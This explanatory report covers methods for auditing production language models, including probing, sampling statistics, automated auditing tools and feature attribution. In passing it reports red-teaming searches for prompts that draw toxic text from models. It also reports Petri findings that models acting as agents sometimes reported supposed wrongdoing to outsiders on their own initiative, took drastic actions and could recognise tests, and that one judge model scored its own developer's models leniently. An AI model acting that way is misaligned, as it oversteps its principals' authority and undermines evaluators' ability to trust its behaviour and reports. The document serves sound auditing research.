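# Black-box probing and feature attribution in audits of production language models

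## What is being audited, and what can an auditor see?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. Companies build such models into chat assistants, coding tools and customer help desks. An audit systematically checks such a product against criteria set beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. The auditor may be an employee of the company, a firm it hires, or an outsider such as a regulator or a journalist.

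Auditors can study a model's behaviour through black-box probing, in which they send it chosen inputs and examine the outputs, or through feature attribution, in which they compute how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output. No published study seems to have compared the two methods on the same commercial service, so a comparison has to draw on theory, on experiments in which researchers train a known behaviour into a model and then look for it, and on separate audits of live services.

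Suppose a customer writes to the assistant on her bank's website to dispute a fee, and signs her name. Someone suspects that the assistant gives different help to people with different names. What would an auditor have to examine?

### The system around the weights

A production model is the language model as customers use it, together with its system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys it), filters, caches and other serving software. The weights, often billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed, are only one part of it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes other parts that many such products have: a memory, a store of documents from which the software retrieves passages, tools such as an account lookup, and code that parses the model's text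 into actions.

Before the bank's model receives a customer's message, software combines it with the system prompt, the fee policy, the account history and the conversation so far. The model continues this longer text. The customer's name may appear in it three or four times, in her signature, her account record and her email address. An auditor who changes only the signature leaves the other copies in place. If the answers differ by name, the cause could be the weights, the system prompt or a retrieval step that fetched a different document.

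### From a prompt to an answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its layers turn these into a list of numbers, a vector *h*, that summarises the whole text up to the last position. Each token *i* in the vocabulary has its own learned vector *wᵢ* and offset *bᵢ*, and its raw score (its logit) is *zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ*. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

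*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

*T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low.

Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support case with four possible next steps, which they treat as single tokens for simplicity. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2.

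A piece of software called the decoder then picks a token. It may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding or "temperature zero". The decoder adds the token to the text, and the computation starts again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token answers, so nobody can audit a model by listing them all.

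### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can answer the same request differently because its tokens are drawn at random. Setting the temperature to zero stops the random drawing, but answers from live services still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent a large Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different completions. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

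He traces this to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, a different order can produce very slightly different scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first, and everything after it can change too. When He substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand completions matched. In a separate speed test, the better version of those routines took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26, which may be why a provider would not use them.

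Prompt caching, like batching, can change the answer to an identical request. A prompt cache stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, such as the bank's system prompt, so that the server need not recompute them for each customer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran every request alone to keep batch size constant. Answers repeated token for token with the cache off, but reusing cached results could change them.

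It is less clear how often any of this matters to an auditor. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt under five batch conditions, in which only the batch of eight diverged from the solo run, at token 58. This shows that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) is more useful here because it measures token probabilities. These hardly changed between runs when they were close to 0 or 1, and changed most when they were between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities for a contested decision, such as whether to look into a disputed fee, are likely to fall in that middle range.

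Customers of these services also can't simply switch the variation off. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists the "seed" setting for repeatable sampling as deprecated and warns that "determinism is not guaranteed". OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets. If the bank's assistant replies once to Emily and once to Lakshmi, and the replies differ, the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the names caused the difference.

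### What an auditor can reach

Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with token probabilities, but not see the model's weights, activations (the numbers passed between layers) or gradients (how fast an output score changes as another number in the computation changes). White-box access includes all of these and sometimes lets the auditor change them. The table separates black-box access with token probabilities from black-box access without them, because they make a large practical difference.

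| Access | What the auditor sees | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to chosen inputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Probes; counts of how often a behaviour occurs; attribution by changing the input and sampling again |
| Token probabilities | The above, plus the probability of each output token and of a few alternatives | Measurement of small shifts without large samples; attribution by changing the input and reading off the change in probability |
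| Gradients and weights | Every internal number | Attribution from gradients; reading and altering activations; retraining towards an objective of the auditor's choice |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. They point out that each level of access includes the ones below it. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can produce text, but not the other way round.

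The middle row is the least dependable in practice. OpenAI's interface can return probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but support varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's user forum, one developer quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature, yet reports getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1. A forum thread is weak evidence about company policy, but this one suggests that an audit test built on token probabilities could stop working at the next model release.

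The term "grey-box" has two meanings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for partial access to the model's internals, in which they include token probabilities, some activations and the ability to train the model further on the auditor's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the deployment (logs, system prompts, document stores and records of tool calls) but not the model's weights. If the bank rents its model from a developer, it would have grey-box access in this second sense, because it can read its own system prompt and its customers' conversations but has no access to gradients. The developer has the gradients but may never have seen the bank's document store. An outside regulator would start with neither, and according to *Frontier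 AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations today have only black-box access. Whether black-box access is enough is disputed.

### Probes, features and attributions

A probe is a set of inputs that the auditor chooses to test a stated hypothesis about a model's outputs. For example, to test whether the assistant offers to look into a fee less often when the customer has an Indian name, the auditor could send pairs of messages that are identical except for the name. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) uses "probing" in another common sense, for methods that test what information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, usually by training a small classifier on the activations. That kind of probe requires white-box access and tests what the model represents internally, which may or may not affect what it writes.

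In feature attribution, a feature is a part of the input, such as a token, a phrase or a field on a form. The attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. The score always depends on a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures the contribution. For example, the score for the name Emily depends on whether the method compares it with another name, a blank or an average over many names. Researchers who study the insides of models often use "feature" differently, to mean a direction in the activations, especially one they found with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A feature in this sense is part of the model's internals rather than its input, and might respond to Indian names in general.

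Training-data attribution scores each training example for how much it contributed to an output, whereas feature attribution scores parts of the input. Feature attribution might point to the signature in the customer's message, while training-data attribution might point to an old web page about bank fraud. Most training-data attribution methods need the training data as well as the weights, so an outside auditor can seldom use them on a commercial model.

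### What the auditor wants to know

Auditors may ask about behaviour, including whether the assistant does a certain thing, how often, and under what conditions. They may also ask which parts of an input an output depends on. Other questions are about privacy, such as whether the developer trained on a given document, whether someone can extract its text from the model, and whether one customer's messages could reach another customer, for instance through a shared cache.

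Black-box probing can show what a model's outputs depend on, as well as how the model behaves. If an auditor changes only the name in a prompt and the rate of helpful answers changes, the name caused the change. The test doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the model, which is consistent with Ciaperoni and colleagues' observation that behavioural tests can reveal unsafe outputs but rarely provide internal causal explanations. Neither probing nor feature attribution reveals the intentions of the people who built the system. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers those intentions when it assigns blame.

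### The bank's assistant, both ways

Suppose that for a message signed "Emily" the four possible next steps have the scores from Hydari and Iqbal's example, with "look up the fee" in first place at 2.5. If signing the same message "Lakshmi" lowered that score to 2.0 (a drop invented for illustration) and left the other three unchanged, the probability of a lookup would fall from 0.637 to 0.516.

An auditor with text-only access who sends each version a hundred times can expect about 64 lookups for Emily and 52 for Lakshmi. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 12 could easily be mistaken for chance. Running the test at temperature zero would remove the noise, but it would be worse. The lookup has the highest score under both names, so greedy decoding would normally choose it every time, and the test would show no difference even though customers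 served at temperature 1 were still treated unequally. An auditor with token probabilities could get both probabilities from a few queries.

For attribution, the auditor takes one real conversation and scores the token "Emily". The simplest method is to replace it with a baseline, here "Lakshmi", and record the change in the probability of a lookup, which is 0.637 − 0.516 = 0.121. This uses the same two queries as the probe. Gradient-based methods compute scores from the model's internals, but attribution through an API is a series of queries, and to that extent it overlaps with probing.

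The two methods still differ in what the auditor varies. With the probe, she tests one hypothesis across many messages and names, which supports a claim about customers in general, or at least about those who write messages like the ones she used. With attribution, she examines every token in one conversation. This tells her little about other conversations, but it may reveal something she had not thought to test, such as the customer's postcode.

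Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, built a tool that only queries the model. For each token, it substitutes the nearest neighbours, the tokens that an embedding function (a program that turns text into vectors) places closest to it. It samples many answers to the original prompt and to each altered one, then tests whether answers to the altered prompts differ from the original answers by more than the original answers differ among themselves. In one illustration, a request for legal advice, the output was sensitive to the person's name, which they present as a reason to investigate further. A message with 40 distinct tokens, at 5 neighbours per token and 20 samples per neighbour, needs 4,000 queries besides those for the original.

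The choice of neighbours creates a further problem for the bank. The closest tokens to "Emily" are probably names like "Emma". If the assistant treats Emily and Emma alike but Lakshmi worse, the tool could give the name a low score while working as intended, and an auditor who concluded from that score that the assistant doesn't discriminate by name would be wrong. To detect the difference, she would need to design a probe by choosing the replacement names herself.

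She also cannot safely compute attributions on an open model and report them as findings about the bank's model. Rauba and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt by importance. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and between GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama-3-8B it was −0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, since the rankings were unstable with few samples, but correlations this low are still a poor basis for substituting one model for another.

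## How does a black-box test turn a model's answers into evidence?

To get evidence from the bank's assistant, the auditor has to state what she expects, write inputs that test only that expectation, collect many answers, score them and work out whether chance could explain the result. Software engineers have long tested programs using only their inputs and outputs. Language models are harder to test because their answers vary and are often free text that someone has to interpret.

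### Stating the hypothesis

An auditor can test whether, at the service's normal settings, the assistant refuses to look into a disputed fee more often when the customer is called Lakshmi than when she is called Emily. The claim that "the assistant is worse for people with Indian names" is too vague to test. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function *g* that is zero or less when the system complies. Here *g* = |*r*_L − *r*_E| − *η*, where *r*_L and *r*_E are the refusal rates for Lakshmi and Emily, and *η* is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate.

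She also has to choose whether to presume that the bank complies. If she does, she carries the burden of proof, and the bank has no incentive to give her data. If she presumes that it doesn't comply, the bank has to show that the gap is small. A significance test can only reject a presumption, so an audit that presumes compliance and finds no significant gap hasn't shown equal treatment. The audit may have been too small to detect a difference.

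### Writing the inputs

The basic input is a minimal pair, two messages that differ only in the thing under test. For the bank, the auditor changes the name everywhere it appears, including in the account record. One pair supports a claim about only one message, so the auditor needs a set of pairs with different fees, tones and lengths.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a testing method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known right answer. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet at an airline should not make its predicted sentiment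 more positive. The tester can generate hundreds of cases like "I didn't love the food" from a template with slots for a negation, a verb and an object.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment-analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold. Replacing one person's name with another changed Google's output in 15.1% of cases. All three services failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Microsoft's team, which already tested its product extensively, found many new bugs in a five-hour session using the method.

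In a user study, eighteen people each spent two hours testing a research model. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average, those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The figures are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain seems to have come from reminding people what to test.

### Fixing the settings and sampling

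Before sending any prompts, the auditor fixes and records the model version, system prompt, temperature and available tools. She should normally use the same temperature that customers get. Each call should start a new conversation so that earlier messages can't influence later answers.

She should also send the Emily and Lakshmi messages in random order. If she sent all the Emily messages on Monday and all the Lakshmi messages on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could produce a gap unrelated to the names. Running the same set of prompts at the start and end of the audit helps reveal such a change.

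Some updates change a model's behavior more than others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020, but those were narrow classifiers. Replacing a chat model with its successor can change far more. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which announces an open-source auditing tool, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about half as high as earlier Claude models for cooperating with misuse. If the bank replaces the model behind its chat window, last year's audit no longer describes the system in use.

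### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose the auditor makes 500 independent calls with each name, and the assistant refuses 12% of the Emily messages and 18% of the Lakshmi messages. The gap is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

*√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.18 × 0.82/500) ≈ 0.0225*

or about 2.25 points. The gap is 2.67 standard errors from zero. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 8 audits out of 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.008). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points.

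That calculation sets *η* to zero. If the auditor tolerates a 2-point gap, she has to test whether the observed 6-point gap is reliably larger than 2 points, and the evidence is weaker (one-sided *p* ≈ 0.04). Proving compliance would also take many calls. Even if both observed rates were exactly 12%, the bank would need about 2,000 calls per name for the 95% interval for the gap to stay within 2 points of zero.

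The result is weaker evidence if this was one of 20 tests. If there are no true differences, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result's p-value of 0.008 is above that. Failing the stricter threshold doesn't clear the bank, because an audit with 500 calls per name would miss a true gap of this size nearly two times in three. It would need about 1,050 calls per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

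A cheaper approach is to use the 20 tests as a screen, then rerun only the suspicious one. The rerun needs new calls because, as Cen and Alur warn, reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Auditors often don't know in advance how many tests they will run, or they choose the next test based on earlier results, and Cen and Alur add that either practice makes the problem worse.

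The calls also need to be independent. If the auditor made the 500 calls by sending 50 messages ten times each, she has evidence from only 50 messages about customers in general, and the formula above may make her far too confident. She should compute the gap for each message and base the standard error on how much those 50 gaps vary.

### Behaviour that appears once in a thousand calls

Many faults that worry auditors are rare. Suppose that in a fraction *p* of conversations, the assistant promises a refund the bank hasn't approved. The probability that one conversation doesn't show the fault is 1 − *p*, and the probability that none of *n* independent conversations shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

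| True rate | 100 calls | 1,000 calls | 3,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

An auditor who sees no false promises in *n* calls can still estimate an upper limit on how often the model makes them. She solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, the rate at which *n* calls would have only a 5% chance of producing no false promises. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3/*n*, so 3,000 calls without a false promise put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate. For a bank with 200,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to about 200 false promises daily. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million calls without a false promise.

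The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts she sampled, whether she drew them at random from real customer conversations or wrote them herself. If a fault occurs only when a customer writes in Welsh, 3,000 clean calls in English are no evidence against it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting how risk grows beyond the number of queries tested. The method starts from the probability that each test query elicits the bad output, then extrapolates using extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample. This could help with a service that handles millions of conversations. It doesn't solve the Welsh problem, because the study varies only the number of queries and leaves out shifts in what people ask.

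### Searching for inputs nobody thought to try

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, an auditor can search for one. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treated this as a mathematical problem. They looked for a prompt *x* and an output *o* that maximise

*φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)*

The first term, *φ*, scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor wants to find, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity followed by an abusive statement. The second rewards outputs that the model is likely to produce from the prompt, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. It ranks every possible replacement with a fast gradient-based approximation, computes the exact score for the top few, and keeps the one that scores highest.

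On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the search found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities. It also found French prompts that the model continued in English. Many prompts were close to gibberish unless the researchers added a term that favoured natural text. When they looked for prompts that would produce specific toxic outputs three tokens long, the search failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those outputs may have been impossible to produce, but a failed search cannot establish that. Jones and colleagues say that certifying that a model lacks a failure is an unsolved problem.

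ARCA needs gradients, so an outside auditor can't run it on the bank's model. But she can run it on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the bank's. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 prompts that had produced toxic comments from GPT-2, and about 20 produced toxic text again. Borrowing prompts is safer than borrowing attribution scores from another model, because the auditor still tests each prompt on the system she is auditing, and one that doesn't transfer wastes a single call.

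### Models that write and run the tests

An auditor can also have a language model write the probes. Jones and colleagues describe a 2022 project in which Perez and colleagues trained one model to write prompts that drew toxic text from another, and used a classifier to score the results. Tools released since 2025 also have models hold long conversations with the target. One of these tools, Petri, starts from a "seed", a short description of a scenario written by a researcher. For the bank, the seed might describe a customer who insists on a refund, to test whether the assistant claims to have approved one. An auditor model then invents the customer, writes a system prompt, simulates the assistant's tools and talks to the target model. If the target refuses, the auditor model can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

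Anthropic first released Petri with 111 seeds and tried it on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The project moved to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns per conversation.

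Petri is good for finding behaviours to investigate, but its scores don't measure how often those behaviours occur in ordinary use. The scores are averages over many scenarios, most of which don't try to elicit the behaviour being scored, so Anthropic advises using them to compare models. Petri's simulated users also differ from real ones. The auditor model that plays them wrote 5.8 times as many questions per message as people did in a large set of real chats, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

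A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behaviour at a time. A model interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios, plays them out with the target model, and scores the results from 1 to 10. The main measure, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Researchers tested Bloom on ten quirks they had given to models through system prompts, and it distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The ordinary model showed the tenth quirk, self-promotion, as often as the altered one.

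An elicitation rate measures how easily a persistent tester can get the behaviour, because the model playing the customer keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Few customers are that persistent, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of customers would see the behaviour.

Both tools depend on someone naming a scenario or a behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigator agent that starts without one. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about what is wrong, and another model checks whether any guess is right. Its success varied widely with its tools and with how the researchers had trained the target. The researchers also gave the agent transcripts from Petri's default seeds, and concluded that those seeds cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic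 found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Automation greatly reduces the work of running each test, but people still supply most of the ideas about what to test.

### Errors in the scoring

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but it is harder to judge whether an answer misleads the customer. With thousands of transcripts, the grader is usually another model, and its grading mistakes are included in the test's result.

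Suppose the grader catches 90% of true refusals but also flags 5% of helpful answers as refusals. True refusal rates of 12% and 18% would then be measured as 15.2% and 20.3%, shrinking the gap from 6 points to about 5. Error rates that differ between groups are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. If both true rates were 12%, but the grader wrongly flagged 5% of helpful answers to Emily and 12% of those to Lakshmi, the measured rates would differ by about 6 points. The auditor should therefore remove the names before grading.

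When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 3,000 calls will produce about 3 real hits and 30 false ones, and someone has to read them all. Missed cases are harder to catch, because nobody reads transcripts that the grader has passed.

Gupta and colleagues compared scores from 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same ordering), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which matters when the result depends on a threshold. But the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four per behaviour on average, and the team had refined its instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. An auditor testing for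 a new behaviour should therefore score a sample of transcripts herself.

A judge can also give the same transcript different scores on different runs. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same transcripts repeatedly, Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. Consistent scores are useful, but they can still be wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models, itself included, lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did. Using several judges from different companies helps reduce such errors, although the judges may still make the same mistakes.

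Grader errors are more dangerous when a test searches for bad outputs. When Jones and colleagues used a neural toxicity classifier as part of their objective, the search returned non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic. They replaced the classifier with a cruder score that added up the toxicity of individual tokens. An auditor model that keeps adjusting its approach to get a high score from a judge could have the same problem.

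### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can change an answer even when the meaning stays the same. In CheckList's tests, replacing neutral words with other neutral words changed the commercial services' outputs in 9% to 16% of cases. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on newer chat models by writing five variants of each of ten scenarios. Scores were stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour and varied a lot for those in between, partly because a score capped at 10 can't vary much when its average is near 10. Repeating identical scenarios gave the same pattern, so an auditor who sees two wordings score differently needs to repeat each one before attributing the difference to the wording.

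The choice of model to play the user can matter even more. One planted quirk made a model grow peppier over the conversation. When most models played the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 in that role they differed by only about 1 point. An auditor who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

Revising the test can change the result too. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewritten seeds and a filter for implausible messages, both meant to make it harder for models to recognise a test. Several targets then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, researchers thought some models had probably missed opportunities for bad behaviour because these had become less obvious. Scores from different versions of a test are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Auditors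 should publish their prompts, settings and grader instructions along with the rates.

### What the counts leave unexplained

A good probe can show which changes to the input affect the output. Anthropic noticed in Petri's transcripts that models playing company agents sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders, so researchers varied one element of the scenario at a time. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they had been told to act autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved. Some still made reports when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly responding to the structure of the story.

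That explains a pattern across many conversations, but not why the assistant refused a particular customer's request. Cen and Alur note that a test of overall compliance may not reveal whether the system made a mistake in a specific case. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to find out either. In another Petri experiment, researchers had an auditor model rewrite the target's reasoning on true-or-false logic puzzles so that it pointed to the opposite answer, then let the target finish. On easier puzzles, models more often ignored the altered reasoning and gave their original answer.

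## How is feature attribution computed for a language model, and how far can its scores be trusted?

When a bank's assistant refuses to look into a fee, an auditor can use many methods to compute attribution scores for the words in the customer's message, and the results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree largely because they measure different things, so each can be correct by its own definition.

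### One refusal, two words

Suppose the message contains the words "lawyer" and "chargeback" (a demand that the card company reverse a payment). We treat each word as one token and ignore the rest of the message. Two hypothetical assistants each refuse with probability 0.1 when neither word is present. The "either-word" assistant refuses with probability 0.9 if at least one of the words is present. The "both-words" assistant refuses with probability 0.9 only if both are present, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

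The simplest method is occlusion, or leave-one-out. The auditor removes token *i* and records the change:

*φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)*

Here *f(x)* is the probability of a refusal given the message *x*. With the either-word assistant, removing "lawyer" or "chargeback" leaves the other word in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and each word scores 0. A reader could conclude from these scores that neither word mattered, although together they caused the whole rise. With the both-words assistant, removing either word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Each word scores 0.8, and the total of 1.6 is twice the real change.

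The zero scores are a practical problem for the bank because the prompt contains several copies of the customer's name. If any one copy is enough to change the answer, removing the copies one at a time gives each a score of zero, so the auditor should treat them all as a single feature.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players, handle redundancy better. The auditor adds the tokens one by one in every possible order and averages the change that each token makes when it arrives:

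*φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

*S* runs over every set of tokens that leaves out *i*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the tokens in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*. Two words have only two orders, so each word's score is the average of what it adds in each. With the either-word assistant, "lawyer" adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.4. With the both-words assistant, it adds nothing if first and 0.8 if second, which also averages 0.4.

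The two Shapley values now add up to the real change of 0.8, a property called completeness. But they are the same for both assistants, so a customer can't tell from them which one she is dealing with. If she deleted "lawyer" and tried again, the either-word assistant would almost certainly refuse, while the both-words assistant would probably help.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the auditor needs the model's output for every subset of the tokens. Twenty tokens have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets. In practice, people average each token's effect over a random sample of the orders in which tokens can be added, or use KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by regression on a sample of subsets.

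LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") also uses regression. It creates many versions of the message with random tokens missing, queries the model on each, and fits a linear formula *g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The scores are the coefficients that minimise

*Σ_z π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²*

The weight *π(z)* is larger for versions closer to the original message. If each missing word cuts the weight to a quarter, the words score 0.16 each with the either-word assistant and 0.64 each with the both-words assistant. With equal weights, all four scores would be 0.4, as with Shapley values. If the weights fell very steeply, the scores would approach the occlusion scores. LIME's results therefore depend on how steeply the weights fall, a setting that someone looking at a chart of highlighted words may never see.

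### Methods that use gradients

An auditor with the weights can compute the gradient of the output with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's first layer. One common score multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

*φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ*

Gradient attribution takes little compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for every token. However, the gradient measures only the slope at the actual message. If the output is flat there, as it can be when the model is already nearly certain to refuse, an important token can score close to zero.

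Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, reduces this problem by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores add up to *f(x) − f(x′)* because the slopes along a path sum to the total change between its ends.

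To apply this to the two words, we can represent them with variables *a* and *b* that run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The smooth function 0.1 + 0.8(*a* + *b* − *ab*) fits the either-word assistant, and 0.1 + 0.8*ab* fits the both-words assistant. At *a* = *b* = 1, the slope for *a* is 0 in the either-word function and 0.8 in the both-words function, the same as the occlusion scores. When both variables rise together from 0 to 1, with *a* = *b* = α, the slopes are 0.8(1 − α) and 0.8α. Both average 0.4, the same as the Shapley values. Real networks are more complicated than these functions, so the methods rarely match exactly.

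| Method | Access | Cost for *n* tokens | Score per word, either-word assistant | Score per word, both-words assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 such passes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion | API | *n* + 1 queries | 0 | 0.8 |
| LIME (weights as above) | API | Often about 1,000 queries | 0.16 | 0.64 |
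| Exact Shapley values | API | 2ⁿ queries | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The API call counts apply only if each query returns the probability of a refusal. With text-only access, that probability has to be estimated from sampled answers. Occlusion on a 40-token message requires 41 versions of the message, so sampling 500 answers per version takes 20,500 calls. Even then, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the highest of the 40 scores may be highest by chance.

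### Compared with what?

A different baseline can change the scores. For the both-words assistant, Integrated Gradients gives "lawyer" and "chargeback" 0.4 each if the baseline message contains neither word. If the baseline message already contains "lawyer", then "chargeback" gets the full 0.8 and "lawyer" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example to argue that both sets of scores are valid because each compares the input with a different alternative.

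To set a baseline for text, an auditor can delete a token, replace it with another word, or replace its embedding with a vector of zeros. The zero vector is a common choice for Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't correspond to any word, and neither do most points on the line between it and the real embedding. Deleting the signature makes the message anonymous, so a deletion-based score for "Lakshmi" mixes the effect of being called Lakshmi with the effect of giving no name. Another name is a better baseline for an auditor who suspects discrimination.

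Shapley values are more complicated when features are correlated, as a customer's name, email address and postcode usually are. If the auditor replaces each feature independently, some test inputs will describe implausible customers, such as one named Lakshmi with Emily's email address. She could instead choose replacements that are likely given the remaining features, but then a postcode that the model ignores could receive credit because it helps predict the name. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Independent replacement is better suited to an audit of whether the assistant uses the name, because it changes only the name.

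Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should also publish the baseline and the other choices used to compute them.

### What generated text adds

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which produce a single output such as "positive" or "negative". With a chat model, the auditor has to decide which output to explain and whether to assign attribution scores to the model's own earlier tokens.

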